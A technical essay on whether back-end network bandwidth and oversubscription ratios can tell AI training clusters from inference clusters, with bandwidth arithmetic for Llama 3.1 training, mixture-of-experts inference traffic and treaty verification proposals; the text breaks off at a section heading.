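# Back-end network bandwidth per accelerator as a marker of training rather than inference clusters

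## The back-end network and why it was read as a sign of training

An AI data centre holds thousands of accelerators, which are chips such as GPUs and Google's TPUs designed for the arithmetic of neural networks. Operators use them for training and inference. Training creates a model by adjusting its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until it better predicts a large body of data. Inference runs the finished model, for instance to answer a user's question. The same chips can do either job, so the number of chips at a site is not enough to tell which job the site is for.

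A dedicated back-end network used to look like a sign of training. Training clusters had one to carry traffic between accelerators in different servers, with one fast network card per accelerator and enough switches to let all of them send at full speed. Inference machines could manage without one, so someone checking compliance with an agreement that restricts training might take such a network as a sign of a training site. How reliable this sign is depends on how much data each job sends between accelerators and on what operators choose to install.

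### The networks of an accelerator server

A common server design puts eight accelerators in one chassis with two CPUs. The fastest links join accelerators within a scale-up domain, a group that shares a local connection such as NVIDIA's NVLink. For years that domain was a single server, but in NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72 it is a rack of 72 accelerators.

Data sent from one accelerator to another outside its domain passes through a network interface card (NIC) into the back-end network, also called the scale-out or east-west fabric. Traffic to users, storage and the outside world takes the front-end, or north-south, network. The names vary a little between vendors. Juniper, a maker of network switches, has a design for clusters of AMD accelerators in which people start training or inference jobs and look at the results through the front-end fabric. In that design, GPUs exchange data over the back-end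 fabric, and storage has its own fabric.

A server's back-end network can provide much more bandwidth per accelerator than its front-end network. NVIDIA's *Networking Physical Topologies* gives guidance for servers with eight B300 accelerators, where each accelerator has its own 800 gigabit-per-second (Gb/s) NIC on the back-end network. The whole server shares two 400 Gb/s ports on the front-end network, which provide 100 Gb/s per accelerator, an eighth of the back-end bandwidth.

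Back-end NICs also differ from ordinary ones in using remote direct memory access (RDMA), which lets the card move data straight into another machine's memory without involving the operating system. IBM built its Vela cluster for training large models, and *The infrastructure powering IBM's Gen AI model development* (2024) describes how its network cards let a GPU in one server access the memory of a GPU in another. IBM expected this to make training faster than it would be over TCP, the internet's usual transport protocol.

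A back-end network can share hardware with the front-end network, though. IBM ran Vela's RDMA traffic over shared Ethernet infrastructure and labelled the packets so that switches could isolate them. NVIDIA merges the back-end and front-end fabrics in its smaller designs to save money. An inspector may therefore find only one network carrying both kinds of traffic.

### Fat-trees and oversubscription

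A switch has a limited number of ports, so a cluster with more than a few dozen accelerators needs several switches. Builders usually connect them in a fat-tree, a layered network with many equal paths between any two endpoints. Accelerators plug into the lower layer, the leaf switches. Each leaf connects to every switch in the upper layer, the spine.

In an example cluster, eight servers hold 64 accelerators, each with its own 400 Gb/s NIC, and each switch has 32 ports of 400 Gb/s. Four leaf switches connect to 16 accelerators each, which leaves 16 ports free on every leaf. If the builder connects all of these to the spine, eight to each of two spine switches, each leaf has as much bandwidth to the spine as to its accelerators. The oversubscription ratio, which is the bandwidth to the accelerators divided by the bandwidth to the spine, is then 1:1. The network is non-blocking, meaning all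 64 accelerators can send at their full 400 Gb/s at once, however they are paired.

Now suppose the builder economises and runs only four cables up from each leaf. The ratio becomes 4:1.

| 64 accelerators at 400 Gb/s | 1:1 | 4:1 |
|---|---|---|
| Cables from each leaf down to accelerators | 16 | 16 |
| Cables from each leaf up to the spine | 16 | 4 |
| Bandwidth entering each leaf from below | 6,400 Gb/s | 6,400 Gb/s |
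| Bandwidth leaving each leaf upward | 6,400 Gb/s | 1,600 Gb/s |
| Share per accelerator when all send to other leaves | 400 Gb/s | 100 Gb/s |
| Cables between the two layers | 64 | 16 |

The accelerators and NICs are identical in the two columns. In the 4:1 network, two accelerators under the same leaf can still exchange data at 400 Gb/s, and so can a pair on different leaves if no other accelerators are sending. The saving reduces bandwidth only when many accelerators send data across leaves at the same time, as they do in a large training job.

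Builders can reduce the problem by choosing which accelerators share a leaf switch. In a rail-optimised layout, accelerators in the same position in every server connect to the same leaf, so each can reach its counterparts in the other servers through a single switch. In the example, each leaf would serve two of the eight positions. NVIDIA's B300 guidance combines this layout with a fully non-blocking fat-tree, and Juniper recommends a rail-optimised back-end with a 1:1 ratio.

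A non-blocking network can deliver less than its theoretical capacity in practice. Many switches use a fixed formula to assign each stream of data to a path. AI jobs produce a few very large streams, while an office network produces thousands of small ones, so two large streams can end up on the same cable while another cable is idle. NVIDIA calls this static distribution suboptimal for AI and balances the load in other ways.

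### What the two jobs send

A large model rarely trains on one accelerator. *The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026) explains that models with hundreds of billions of parameters exceed both the memory and the computing power of a single machine, and that GPT-3 reportedly trained on more than 10,000 GPUs. Accelerators that share the work have to exchange parameters, intermediate results and gradients. A gradient measures how strongly, and in which direction, a small change to each parameter would alter the model's error.

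The simplest way to spread training across accelerators is data parallelism. The operator sets up several replicas, each made up of one or more accelerators that hold a full copy of the model, and gives each replica different data. At every step, the replicas combine their gradients and apply the same update, which keeps the copies identical. If a replica splits the model across many accelerators, by layer or by slices of a layer, those accelerators must also exchange intermediate results.

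Inference on a language model has two phases. The model reads the whole prompt in prefill, then generates the answer in decode, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To avoid rereading the earlier tokens at each step, the accelerator stores intermediate values for them, called keys and values, in a KV cache, which decode needs to continue the text.

Many recent models are mixture-of-experts (MoE) models, which pass each token through only a few of their many sub-networks, called experts. This lets a model have many parameters without using all of them on every token. An operator can place the experts on different accelerators, and tokens must then travel between accelerators during inference as well as training.

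### The original argument

Each parameter has one gradient value, so Avesani and colleagues approximate the size of the gradients as the number of parameters times the bytes per value. For a model with 100 billion parameters and two-byte gradients, the accelerators must combine 200 gigabytes at every step. Network traffic also depends on how the accelerators organise the exchange, but it scales with the size of the model. The accelerators may have to wait for the exchange to finish. In some of the studies that Avesani and colleagues review, communication takes a significant share of training time, and in some settings it becomes the main bottleneck. This gives an operator with thousands of accelerators a strong reason to buy a network that keeps them busy.

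Early language model inference, unlike training, needed little network bandwidth between servers. The model ran on one accelerator or on the eight in a single server, which exchanged data over the scale-up link. Only prompts and answers crossed the network, and a thousand tokens of text take up a few kilobytes. To serve more users, the operator added more servers, each with its own copy of the model. The copies didn't need to exchange data because they weren't being trained.

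A fast back-end network is expensive, and training at scale needs one while inference does not, so a site that has one is probably used for training.

In its B300 guidance, NVIDIA still says that a site used only for inference may leave out the back-end network. One accelerator can hold a model of roughly 120 billion parameters. A larger model can spread over the eight accelerators of one server, which by simple multiplication gives room for about 960 billion. NVIDIA adds that running a model across several accelerators performs no better than running separate copies. A site without the back-end network cannot train models. The operator can add the network later, but this could involve significant downtime and reconfiguration.

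That conclusion assumes that the model fits in one server and that spreading it across more servers isn't worthwhile. Both assumptions are reasonable for a company that serves a mid-sized model to its own staff. They are much less safe for the largest services, which may place experts on different servers, or run prefill on one machine and send the KV cache to another for decode.

Juniper's *Inference Requirements* distinguishes training, which sends large flows between GPUs over back-end fabrics, from inference, which mostly sends requests and responses between clients, load balancers and inference servers. Juniper therefore judges an inference design by whether its front-end network forwards traffic with predictable delay, grows with the number of users and keeps working when a link fails.

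The network that Juniper tested on this basis, its *Frontend Fabric Topology*, is a front-end network for inference. It has four leaf switches and two spine switches. Servers of AMD accelerators attach by 400 Gb/s links, and the machines that generate test requests and balance the load attach at 100 Gb/s. Its general layout and port speed match those of the 64-accelerator fat-tree, so two layers of switches and 400 Gb/s ports are not enough to identify a back-end network. That requires knowing what each cable connects and how many cables there are for each accelerator.

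The argument also never covered all of AI. Recommendation systems, which choose the next video or advertisement, have for years often kept their parameters on separate machines called parameter servers. *Deploying RDMA for Distributed Inference and Training at Scale* (Huang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. When a user opens the app, a machine called a ranker fetches the parameters it needs from many parameter servers at once, evaluates the models and returns a ranking. Messages range from kilobytes to megabytes. One production inference workload used 124 rankers and 300 parameter servers, and moving it from TCP to RDMA cut the average time to fetch parameters by 35.7%. By January 2022, ByteDance's systems for inference and training together covered tens of thousands of machines. Some inference therefore already relied on a fast RDMA network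 while the division between the two jobs still held for language models, so an observer who took RDMA between servers as a sign of training would have been wrong.

### Why a verifier wants a marker

Several proposals for international agreements on AI would forbid large training runs but allow inference. The most explicit is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a 2025 draft treaty. It would ban training runs above 10^24 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), require parties to report runs above 10^22, and let people keep using existing models. Its monitoring of chips would start by determining whether they are doing inference on existing models or training new ones. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) relies on the same division between permitted inference on existing models and prohibited large-scale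 training.

Under such rules, the verifier has the difficult task of showing that a hall full of accelerators is not training anything large. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) divide this task into three steps: locating the chips, ruling out sites that could not support a large training run, and checking what the remaining sites are doing. A reliable network marker would help with the second step. If a site has no back-end network, and NVIDIA is right that such a site cannot train models, inspectors can spend their time elsewhere. Scher and Thiergart instead propose ruling out sites by the type or number of their chips, but they worry that even this would exclude too many sites, since several sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each might train one model together. They also suggest turning the marker into a rule by capping the bandwidth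 between groups of chips at a level high enough for inference tokens but too low for gradients.

Network equipment, like chips, appeals to verifiers because it is physical. An operator has to buy switches, cables and NICs, ship them and install them in racks, where they stay, but can copy software in seconds and hide it on a disk. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, bases its case for hardware-based verification on the argument that computing hardware, as a physical asset, is easier to control verifiably than data or algorithms. The draft treaty counts networking equipment as AI hardware alongside the chips. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* brief lists the division of computing resources between training and inference among the things verifiers could check now or in the near future.

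All this assumes that the inspector gets inside. Harack and colleagues distinguish unilateral methods, such as satellite images and espionage, from cooperative ones, in which the inspected state helps to show that it complies. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), satellites can reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, or some 10,000 H100-class accelerators, chiefly by their cooling equipment. But satellite images don't show the cabling inside. Purchase records might reveal an order for switches, but finding the oversubscription ratio of an installed network requires access to the room or the cabling plan.

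### Three things to observe

"A fast back-end network" runs together several properties that an inspector would establish separately, and that can point in different directions.

**NIC bandwidth per accelerator** is the easiest to read. NVIDIA includes it in the names of its server configurations for business customers. A 2-8-9-400 server has two CPUs, eight accelerators, nine NICs and 400 Gb/s of back-end bandwidth per accelerator. Eight of the NICs serve the back-end network and one serves the front-end. A 2-8-5-200 server has only four back-end NICs, so each pair of accelerators shares one and the bandwidth per accelerator falls to 200 Gb/s. One NIC per accelerator is therefore common but not universal. A NIC's rated speed can also be higher than the speed at which it connects. NVIDIA's B300 guidance allows a cheaper variant in which a NIC capable of 800 Gb/s connects to the network at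 400 Gb/s, with transceivers that make it easy to switch to the higher speed later.

**The oversubscription ratio** is harder to check, since the inspector has to count the cables between switch layers as well as those to the servers. It is also the property that legal definitions have omitted. President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 in October 2023, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. It required companies to report any cluster of machines in one data centre "transitively connected" by networking of over 100 Gb/s, with a capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second "for training AI" (Federal Register, 2023). A Commerce Department proposal would have raised the networking figure to 300 Gb/s (Federal Register, 2024). Neither text requires that all the machines be able to send at that speed at once, so the 4:1 and 1:1 networks in the example both meet the networking threshold.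 It is also unclear whether the figure applies to a cable, a server or an accelerator. For a server with eight 400 Gb/s NICs, the bandwidth counted can differ by a factor of eight depending on the interpretation.

In those definitions, the number of accelerators joined at that bandwidth probably mattered more than the bandwidth itself. An H100 performs 989 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision, so reaching 10^20 operations per second takes roughly 100,000 of them, and any cluster that large already has a network faster than 100 Gb/s. NVIDIA's designs for businesses join 32 to 256 accelerators and serve a mix of uses, including inference, fine-tuning and some training. Its designs for cloud companies start at 128 servers and go beyond 16,000 accelerators, and NVIDIA intends them for training foundation models and for renting out GPUs. The smaller designs derive from the larger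 ones, so an inspector who looked into a single rack could find the same server with the same eight back-end NICs in either, and would learn more from the number of racks the network joins.

The draft treaty sets a much lower bandwidth threshold than the American rules did. It covers any group of chips with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s, and it treats chips as one cluster if they share a location, work together, or have more than 25 Gb/s of total bandwidth between their servers. Its drafters chose 25 Gb/s because that is faster than an internet connection outside a data centre. A single 400 Gb/s NIC has sixteen times that bandwidth. The threshold makes sense for deciding which clusters need monitoring, but it is not meant to distinguish training clusters from inference clusters and could not do so.

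### Installed capacity and measured traffic

All three of these properties describe the traffic a network could carry, and an inspector needs different tools to find out what it actually carries. A 400 Gb/s port looks the same whether gradients fill it around the clock or a few health checks cross it every minute.

Installed capacity limits how much data a job can move. If the cables between two groups of accelerators can carry 100 Gb/s, no job can send more than that between them, whatever the operator says or intends. A high limit rules out very little. The owner may have bought the network for training and now use it for inference, or may rent out the machines and need to provide for the most demanding potential customer. NVIDIA's larger designs combine foundation-model training with GPU rental, which suggests that the second case is common.

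Measuring traffic requires attaching equipment to the network and trusting its readings. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway with network taps that captures, hashes and time-stamps everything that enters or leaves a data centre. The operator must later show that its declared workloads account for the recorded traffic. A gateway at the edge of the site would not capture gradients that pass between accelerators inside it, so the method depends on matching declared computations to their inputs and outputs. Taps or meters on the back-end network would measure the traffic between accelerators more directly. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for agreements, of which four include some form of verification with equipment outside the chip and five include restrictions on bandwidth or latency.

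Even a perfect meter on the back-end network would record only the volume, timing and endpoints of traffic. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes bandwidth monitors of this kind, which engineers could fit to existing hardware, and notes that they can show communication patterns over time but not the computation that produces them. A verifier would still have to work out from those patterns whether the cluster was running training or inference, which is reliable only to the extent that the two produce different traffic.

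## How much bandwidth training needs and why training clusters install more

Data-parallel training repeats the same step many thousands of times. In the forward pass, each replica runs its data through the model layer by layer and compares the predictions with the correct answers. In the backward pass, it goes through the layers in reverse order to calculate the gradients. The replicas exchange and average these gradients before they update their parameters. In the simplest version, no replica starts the next step until this exchange has finished.

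In one stage of training Llama 3.1 405B, for example, a model with 405 billion parameters, Meta used 16,384 H100 GPUs in 128 replicas of 128 GPUs each, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). At each step, each replica processed 131,072 tokens (16 sequences of 8,192). Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass, and each GPU performed about 400 trillion useful operations per second. One step therefore took about 6.2 seconds.

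### From 8 Gb/s to 24 Gb/s

Scher and Thiergart used this model to estimate how much data a replica exchanges with the others during training, and compared that with the far smaller traffic of inference tokens. They assume two bytes per gradient, so a replica sends about 812 GB of gradients at each step and receives the same amount in averaged gradients. Over 6.2 seconds, that is 131 GB/s in each direction for the whole replica, or about 1 GB/s (8 Gb/s) for each of its 128 GPUs.

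Meta had installed 400 Gb/s per GPU, about 50 times as much. But 8 Gb/s understates what an operator would buy, because a real exchange must move more data in less time.

In this estimate, a central machine, called a parameter server, collects the gradients from every replica, averages them and sends the result back. With 128 replicas, the server would need a connection of almost 17,000 GB/s in each direction. Operators avoid this bottleneck with an all-reduce, in which the GPUs add up the gradients among themselves and each gets the total. Scher and Thiergart note that an all-reduce takes more bandwidth per replica than their baseline.

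*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes the ring all-reduce that Meta uses between replicas. The N GPUs that hold the same part of the model in different replicas form a ring, and each divides its gradients into N portions. In the first phase, the reduce-scatter, every GPU sends a portion to its right-hand neighbour, which adds its own values and passes the sum on. After N − 1 rounds, each GPU has the complete sum for one portion. In the second phase, the all-gather, the complete sums travel round the ring for another N − 1 rounds, until every GPU has all of them.

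Each round moves 1/N of the data, so a GPU sends 2(N − 1)/N times the size of its gradients, or nearly twice their size in a long ring. Each GPU in the Llama example holds 1/128 of the model and has 6.3 GB of gradients. In a ring of 128 GPUs, it sends 12.6 GB per step and receives the same amount, and the average rises to 16 Gb/s.

Meta's own exchange probably involved more data. Meta summed the gradients at four bytes per value to keep training stable. It also used fully sharded data parallelism, in which each GPU updates only its own portion of the parameters after the reduce-scatter, and the all-gather then distributes the updated parameters instead of the gradients. At four bytes per gradient and two per parameter, a GPU would send about 19 GB per step, an average of 24 Gb/s, which is still only 6% of the bandwidth Meta installed.

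### Waiting and overlap

Timing explains the rest of the gap. If the GPUs stop computing while they exchange gradients, the two-byte ring all-reduce on a 16 Gb/s network would add 6.2 seconds to each step and leave the GPUs idle half the time. Each GPU needs about 325 Gb/s to keep the exchange to 5% of the original step, or 0.31 seconds. An operator who reasons this way buys 400 Gb/s NICs and leaves them nearly unused while the GPUs compute.

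According to @Scale's *Alibaba HPN*, the summary of a talk about Alibaba's training network, each host in a training job sends periodic bursts of traffic, for example at 400 Gb/s.

However, the GPUs can exchange gradients while they compute. The backward pass starts with the last layer, so the GPUs can exchange that layer's gradients while they calculate those of earlier layers. The backward pass takes about two-thirds of the computing time, or 4.1 seconds. If the exchange could use all of that time, 24 Gb/s would be enough for the two-byte all-reduce, and the GPUs would hardly wait.

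That is the ideal case. A replica usually processes its sequences in several small batches and adds up the gradients as it goes, so the totals become final only during the last backward pass. If a Llama replica processed its 16 sequences one at a time, this last pass would take each GPU roughly 0.26 seconds. Completing the reduce-scatter in that time would require about 195 Gb/s with two-byte gradients, or 390 Gb/s with the four-byte gradients that Meta used. The all-gather is less urgent because it can overlap with the next forward pass.

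| Llama 3.1 405B, two-byte gradients | Data each GPU sends | Time available | Bandwidth per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter server, spread over the whole step | 6.3 GB | 6.2 s | 8 Gb/s |
| Ring all-reduce, spread over the whole step | 12.6 GB | 6.2 s | 16 Gb/s |
| Ring all-reduce during the whole backward pass | 12.6 GB | 4.1 s | 24 Gb/s |
| Reduce-scatter during the last of 16 backward passes | 6.3 GB | 0.26 s | 195 Gb/s |
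| Ring all-reduce with the GPUs idle for 5% of the step | 12.6 GB | 0.31 s | 325 Gb/s |

All five rows describe the same model on the same GPUs. The bandwidth that training needs depends on how much delay the operator will accept and how well the software overlaps communication with computation. A 400 Gb/s NIC is a reasonable purchase for this job, but a much slower one is also reasonable if the software is good and the operator can accept some delay.

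### What raises or lowers the requirement

It might seem that larger models need faster networks. For a dense model, which uses all its parameters on every token, they don't. Let P be the number of parameters, g the number of GPUs in a replica, B the number of tokens a replica processes per step, and F the number of operations each GPU performs per second. With two-byte gradients and a long ring:

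- data each GPU sends per step ≈ 4P/g bytes
- length of a step ≈ 6PB/(gF) seconds
- average bandwidth per GPU ≈ 2F/(3B) bytes per second

P and g cancel. A larger model has more gradients to exchange, but the computation takes proportionally longer. The required bandwidth therefore depends on the speed of the chip and the number of tokens each replica processes between exchanges. A chip that is twice as fast needs twice the bandwidth, which is one reason NIC speeds have risen along with chip speeds.

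When an operator adds GPUs to finish training sooner, each replica processes fewer tokens per step. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes a training stage on 8,192 GPUs in 64 replicas, each processing 262,144 tokens per step, for which the formula gives about 9 Gb/s. When Meta used 16,384 GPUs, it kept the total tokens per step the same, so each of the 128 replicas processed half as many and the required bandwidth rose to 16 Gb/s.

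At some point the network becomes the bottleneck. *RAPID-LLM* (2025) simulated the training of Llama 3.1 405B on 128 to 4,096 GPUs with a fixed batch size, and searched for the best way to divide the work at each cluster size. It compared servers with 400 GB/s of network bandwidth, or 400 Gb/s for each of eight GPUs, with servers that had half as much. Up to 2,048 GPUs, halving the bandwidth made no visible difference. At 4,096, training took 1.64 times as long on the slower network. These results are simulated, but they fit the arithmetic, in which lower bandwidth has little effect until the cluster reaches a certain size and then abruptly slows training.

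MoE models need more bandwidth than dense models for the same computation. Every parameter has a gradient, but each token uses only some of the parameters, so the requirement is multiplied by the ratio of total to active parameters. A model that uses a tenth of its parameters on each token would need 160 Gb/s, compared with 16 Gb/s for the dense model, if its replicas process the same number of tokens per step.

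An operator can compensate with larger replicas that process more tokens. In the system that Salpekar and colleagues tested on 98,000 GPUs, Meta settled on 10 to 20 replicas of thousands of GPUs each, and an average step took about 20 seconds. Meta had trained a model of 2 trillion parameters on about 32,000 GPUs. If a system like the larger one trained a model of that size with 16 replicas, each GPU would send about 1.2 GB of two-byte gradients per step, an average of only half a gigabit per second.

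### Traffic within a replica

A replica of thousands of GPUs has to split the model among them, which adds traffic beyond the gradients. If gradients were the only traffic, modest networks would be enough for even the largest clusters.

**Tensor parallelism** splits each layer across several GPUs, which each compute a slice and combine their results before the next layer. It needs the most bandwidth and the shortest delays. For Llama 3, Meta split each layer across eight GPUs within one server, connected by NVLink.

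**Sequence or context parallelism** divides a long text among GPUs, which must then share keys and values. Meta used it to train Llama 3 on texts of 131,072 tokens.

**Pipeline parallelism** gives each GPU, or group of GPUs, a block of consecutive layers. Only the activations, the intermediate results for each token, pass from one block to the next, and their gradients come back. In Llama 3.1 405B, the activations for a token are 16,384 numbers, or about 33 kilobytes at two bytes each. For the 131,072 tokens of a step, neighbouring blocks exchange 4.3 GB in each direction. If the eight GPUs on either side share the transfer, each sends about 1.1 GB of activations and gradients per step, an average of 1.4 Gb/s. Meta gave each GPU several smaller blocks to reduce idle time, which multiplies this traffic by the number of blocks per GPU.

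**Expert parallelism** puts more strain on the back-end network. In each mixture-of-experts (MoE) layer, tokens have to reach the accelerators that hold their experts, and the results have to return before the next layer can start. The same happens in reverse during the backward pass. Each accelerator may send different data to every other one, a pattern known as all-to-all. DeepSeek trained its V3 model with 64-way expert parallelism across eight servers of eight GPUs each. If tokens were assigned to experts at random, seven-eighths of these transfers would leave the server.

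Huawei (2025) gives rough sizes for all five, using the example of a model with about 2 trillion parameters. Sequence parallelism dominates because the model trains on sequences of a million tokens.

| Type of parallelism | Traffic in Huawei's example | How far it has to travel |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence | 8,573 GB | Within a replica |
| Tensor | 1,350 GB | Within a replica, usually one server or rack |
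| Expert | 42 GB | Within a replica, often between servers |
| Data | 40 GB | Between replicas, across the whole cluster |
| Pipeline | 11 GB | Within a replica, from one block of layers to the next |

Data parallelism accounts for 0.4% of the total, and it is the only one of the five that has to cross the whole cluster. Its traffic is also the easiest to hide behind computation. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) reports that in Meta's training jobs, GPUs often have to wait for an entire tensor-parallel transfer. Computation partly hides expert and pipeline traffic, and it often hides the data-parallel exchanges between replicas well, despite their large volume.

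Meta accordingly keeps each replica within one zone of a data centre or one building. The replicas exchange gradients between buildings, where messages take 30 times as long to arrive as within a rack. The need for a fast back-end network therefore comes largely from traffic within each replica, especially when its experts are on different servers. An MoE model that spreads its experts across servers for inference will have similar traffic, even though inference exchanges no gradients.

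### Does training need a non-blocking network?

Even if each accelerator needs a fast NIC, the network between accelerators may not have to be non-blocking across the whole cluster, and two of the best-known training networks from around 2024 were not.

Meta's Llama 3 cluster had 24,000 GPUs in eight pods of 3,072. The network was non-blocking within each pod but had a 7:1 oversubscription ratio between pods, so each GPU had about 57 Gb/s if all of them sent data to other pods at once. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B across several pods on this network.

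The ring all-reduce helps explain why this worked. A pod has room for 24 of the 128-GPU replicas. If each ring passes through all the replicas in one pod before it moves to the next pod, only one in 24 GPUs sends its data out of the pod. The gradient exchange then uses at most 1/24 of the pod's full outbound bandwidth, and the 7:1 network provides 1/7.

Alibaba went further with its HPN network, which joins about 15,000 GPUs, roughly as many as fit in one of its buildings, in a single pod. wuql20, in *[Paper Notes] Alibaba HPN*, a reader's notes on the company's paper, gives an oversubscription ratio of 15:1 between pods, where Alibaba expected to send pipeline traffic. Few jobs at the time needed more than 15,000 GPUs, so the narrow links would rarely have mattered.

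*On Topology's Role in ML Training Performance* (McClure, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) explains mathematically why some traffic needs less capacity in the middle of the network than other traffic. It compares fat-trees with the torus, a grid used with Google's TPUs in which each accelerator connects directly to its neighbours. In an all-gather, every accelerator receives all the others' data over its own links, and the speed of those links determines how long this takes, regardless of the rest of the network. The speed of an all-to-all also depends on how much the middle of the network can carry. According to the paper's formulas, if each accelerator has the same total bandwidth in both networks and delays are negligible, a three-dimensional torus completes an all-gather as fast as a non-blocking fat-tree. Under the same conditions, an all-to-all takes about three times as long on the torus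 with 64 accelerators and 12 times as long with 4,096.

The case for a non-blocking network rests mainly on expert parallelism, and its strength depends on how much of the all-to-all traffic the GPUs have to wait for. *Astral* (Meng, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) reports measurements from Tencent in which oversubscription at the top layer of switches cut the speed of a pure all-to-all test by up to 52% but slowed model training by at most 3%. Training slowed so much less because about 85% of the communication time overlapped with computation. Oversubscription barely affected dense models, since most of their traffic stays below the top layer, but it affected MoE models more.

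Some designs even leave out part of the network. A rail-only network connects accelerators across servers only if they are in the same position in their servers, and sends all other traffic through NVLink inside a server. In a *Research Statement*, its designer says this cuts network cost by 38% to 77% with no loss of performance, and estimates that 40% of network capacity sits idle during language model training. Alibaba considered a similar design for its second layer of switches but rejected it as too inflexible for future models, such as MoE models. Meng and colleagues make the same objection.

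This evidence suggests that an operator without a non-blocking network across the whole cluster has to choose more carefully where to put each job, but not that large-scale training requires such a network.

### Training clusters in 2025 and 2026

Many operators now pay to avoid that problem. Tencent measured a loss of only 3% but still built its Astral network with a 1:1 ratio at every layer, in a design that extends to 512,000 GPUs. On a cluster of that size, 3% is the work of more than 15,000 GPUs. The 1:1 ratio also made sense because Tencent rents capacity to customers whose jobs end up scattered over several pods as their demands grow and shrink, and because MoE models were becoming more common.

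OpenAI and Microsoft similarly aim for a non-blocking network in their largest training clusters to make it simpler to place jobs. *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* (Araujo, Chow and colleagues, 2026) describes the network design behind these clusters, some of which have an 800 Gb/s NIC for each GPU. *NVIDIA Spectrum-X* (Khashab, Gran Alcoz and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes NVIDIA's networks for large training clusters as typically non-blocking, so that a job runs equally well wherever the scheduler puts it. Customers have installed Spectrum-X in clusters with more than a million GPUs in total.

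A non-blocking network has also become cheaper to build at this scale. With the switches that Araujo and colleagues consider, a conventional three-layer network at 800 Gb/s can connect at most 65,536 GPUs. Their alternative splits each NIC into eight 100 Gb/s ports and connects these to eight separate networks, called planes. Each switch can then serve 512 ports at 100 Gb/s instead of 64 at 800 Gb/s, so two layers are enough for 131,072 GPUs. This takes two-thirds of the optical components and three-fifths of the switches of a three-layer network. According to the SONiC Foundation, Microsoft's Fairwater data centre uses a related layout to connect up to 512,000 GPUs in two layers. That is about four times the non-blocking limit of 131,072, but the design is also "multi-rail", so it may consist of several such networks side by side.

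Spare capacity also protects against delays, because in synchronous training every GPU waits for the slowest transfer. Araujo and colleagues report that an entire 50,000-GPU training job slowed by about 25% for a minute when a faulty optical component briefly interrupted one link to each of four servers, three of which were part of the job. According to Khashab and colleagues, a transfer of a few tens of megabytes at 800 Gb/s takes only hundreds of microseconds, so even a short queue at a switch noticeably lengthens it. A network sized for average traffic would have no margin for such failures or queues.

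Meta has kept its networks oversubscribed, though less than before. For its Llama 4-era clusters, which have more than 100,000 GPUs in several buildings, it cut the oversubscription ratio between zones from 7:1 to 2.8:1, and the same ratio applies between buildings. Si and colleagues explain that Meta wanted more bandwidth for larger jobs that combine several kinds of parallelism. In its newer Prometheus cluster, which will connect tens of thousands of GPUs in several buildings, the ratio up to the layer that joins the buildings is typically about 4.5:1, according to Meta's *Building Prometheus* (2026). Huawei's UB-Mesh design also deliberately gives successive layers less bandwidth, to match the pattern in its traffic table.

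Companies have thus trained large models on networks with top-layer oversubscription ratios from 1:1 to at least 7:1. An inspector can infer from a non-blocking network that the operator wanted to be able to place jobs anywhere, which is as useful to a company that rents out GPUs as to one that trains its own models. An oversubscribed top layer is not evidence against training, especially if the pods below it are large and non-blocking.

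The oversubscription ratio can be higher still between distant sites, where bandwidth is most expensive. Tencent pays about $250,000 a year to rent 300 kilometres of optical fibre. In experiments, it ran one training job across data centres and sent only pipeline traffic between them. Training did not slow down with 8:1 oversubscription between the sites, and it slowed by 4.6% at 32:1. Tencent used ordinary training software, without methods that exchange updates rarely or in compressed form.

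## Mixture-of-experts inference and its traffic between accelerators

When a large MoE model's experts are spread over many accelerators, each token goes to several accelerators in almost every layer, during both prompt processing and answer generation.

The best-documented example is DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), it has 671 billion parameters, of which each token uses 37 billion. Of its 61 layers, 58 are MoE layers. Each MoE layer has one shared expert, which every token uses, and 256 routed experts, of which each token uses eight. Some 2026 models, such as GLM-5.1, also route each token to eight of 256 experts.

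### One token through one layer

The model represents each token as a list of numbers (7,168 in DeepSeek-V3), which each layer changes in two stages. The first, attention, uses the KV cache to take earlier tokens into account. The second, a feed-forward network, processes each token separately. An MoE layer replaces this network with many smaller ones, called experts.

Suppose a token is on accelerator A when attention finishes. As *One-Sided Expert-Parallel All-to-All for Mixture-of-Experts Inference over NVLink* (2026) explains, the rest of the layer then works like this:

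1. **Routing.** A small network called the router scores every expert for this token and picks the eight with the highest scores.
2. **Dispatch.** A sends a copy of the token's 7,168 numbers to each accelerator that holds one of these experts.
3. **Computation.** Each of those accelerators runs its experts on the tokens it has received, which come from many different accelerators.
4. **Combine.** The results, again 7,168 numbers from each expert, return to A, which adds them up with more weight on the experts that scored higher.

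The next layer can't start on this token until A has the sum, and its router may pick experts on different accelerators. So the token makes 58 round trips before the model can produce the next one. The next token then makes its own 58 round trips, which can't start earlier because each token depends on the one before it.

DeepSeek uses one byte per number for dispatch and two for combine. If all eight copies cross the network, a token causes 172 kilobytes of traffic per layer and about 10 megabytes in total. A thousand-token answer, which is a few kilobytes of text, causes up to 10 gigabytes of traffic between accelerators.

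All the accelerators in the group do this at the same time with their own tokens, which produces the same all-to-all pattern as expert parallelism in training. The amount of data sent to each accelerator depends on the router's choices. If many tokens need the same expert, the other experts may have to wait for it. *Joint Effects of GPU Server Topology, Parallelism, and Congestion Control* (2026) lists this problem among the overheads of MoE inference.

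### Why operators spread experts so widely

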